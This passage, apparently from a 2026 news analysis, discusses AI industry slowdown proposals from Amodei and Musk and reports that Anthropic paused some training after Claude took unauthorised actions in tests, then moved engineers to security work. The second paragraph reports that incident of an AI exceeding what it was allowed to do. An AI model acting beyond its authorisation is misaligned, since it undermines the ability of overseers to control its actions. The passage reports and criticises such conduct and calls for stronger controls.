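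Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown but thought research was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* (2026). He suggested that companies could withhold new abilities from the public instead. That might be the worst version of the policy, because patients and scientists would wait for the benefits while the companies kept using their best models to build better ones.

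The slowdowns so far have been voluntary and brief. After Claude took unauthorised actions in tests, Anthropic paused some training and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Product teams stopped developing new features, and each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work. Diario TI adds that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, so at least some of the time went on repairs. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that such changes were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". He said the companies still seemed to lack serious controls to prevent such incidents and needed to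 use the extra time to build them.
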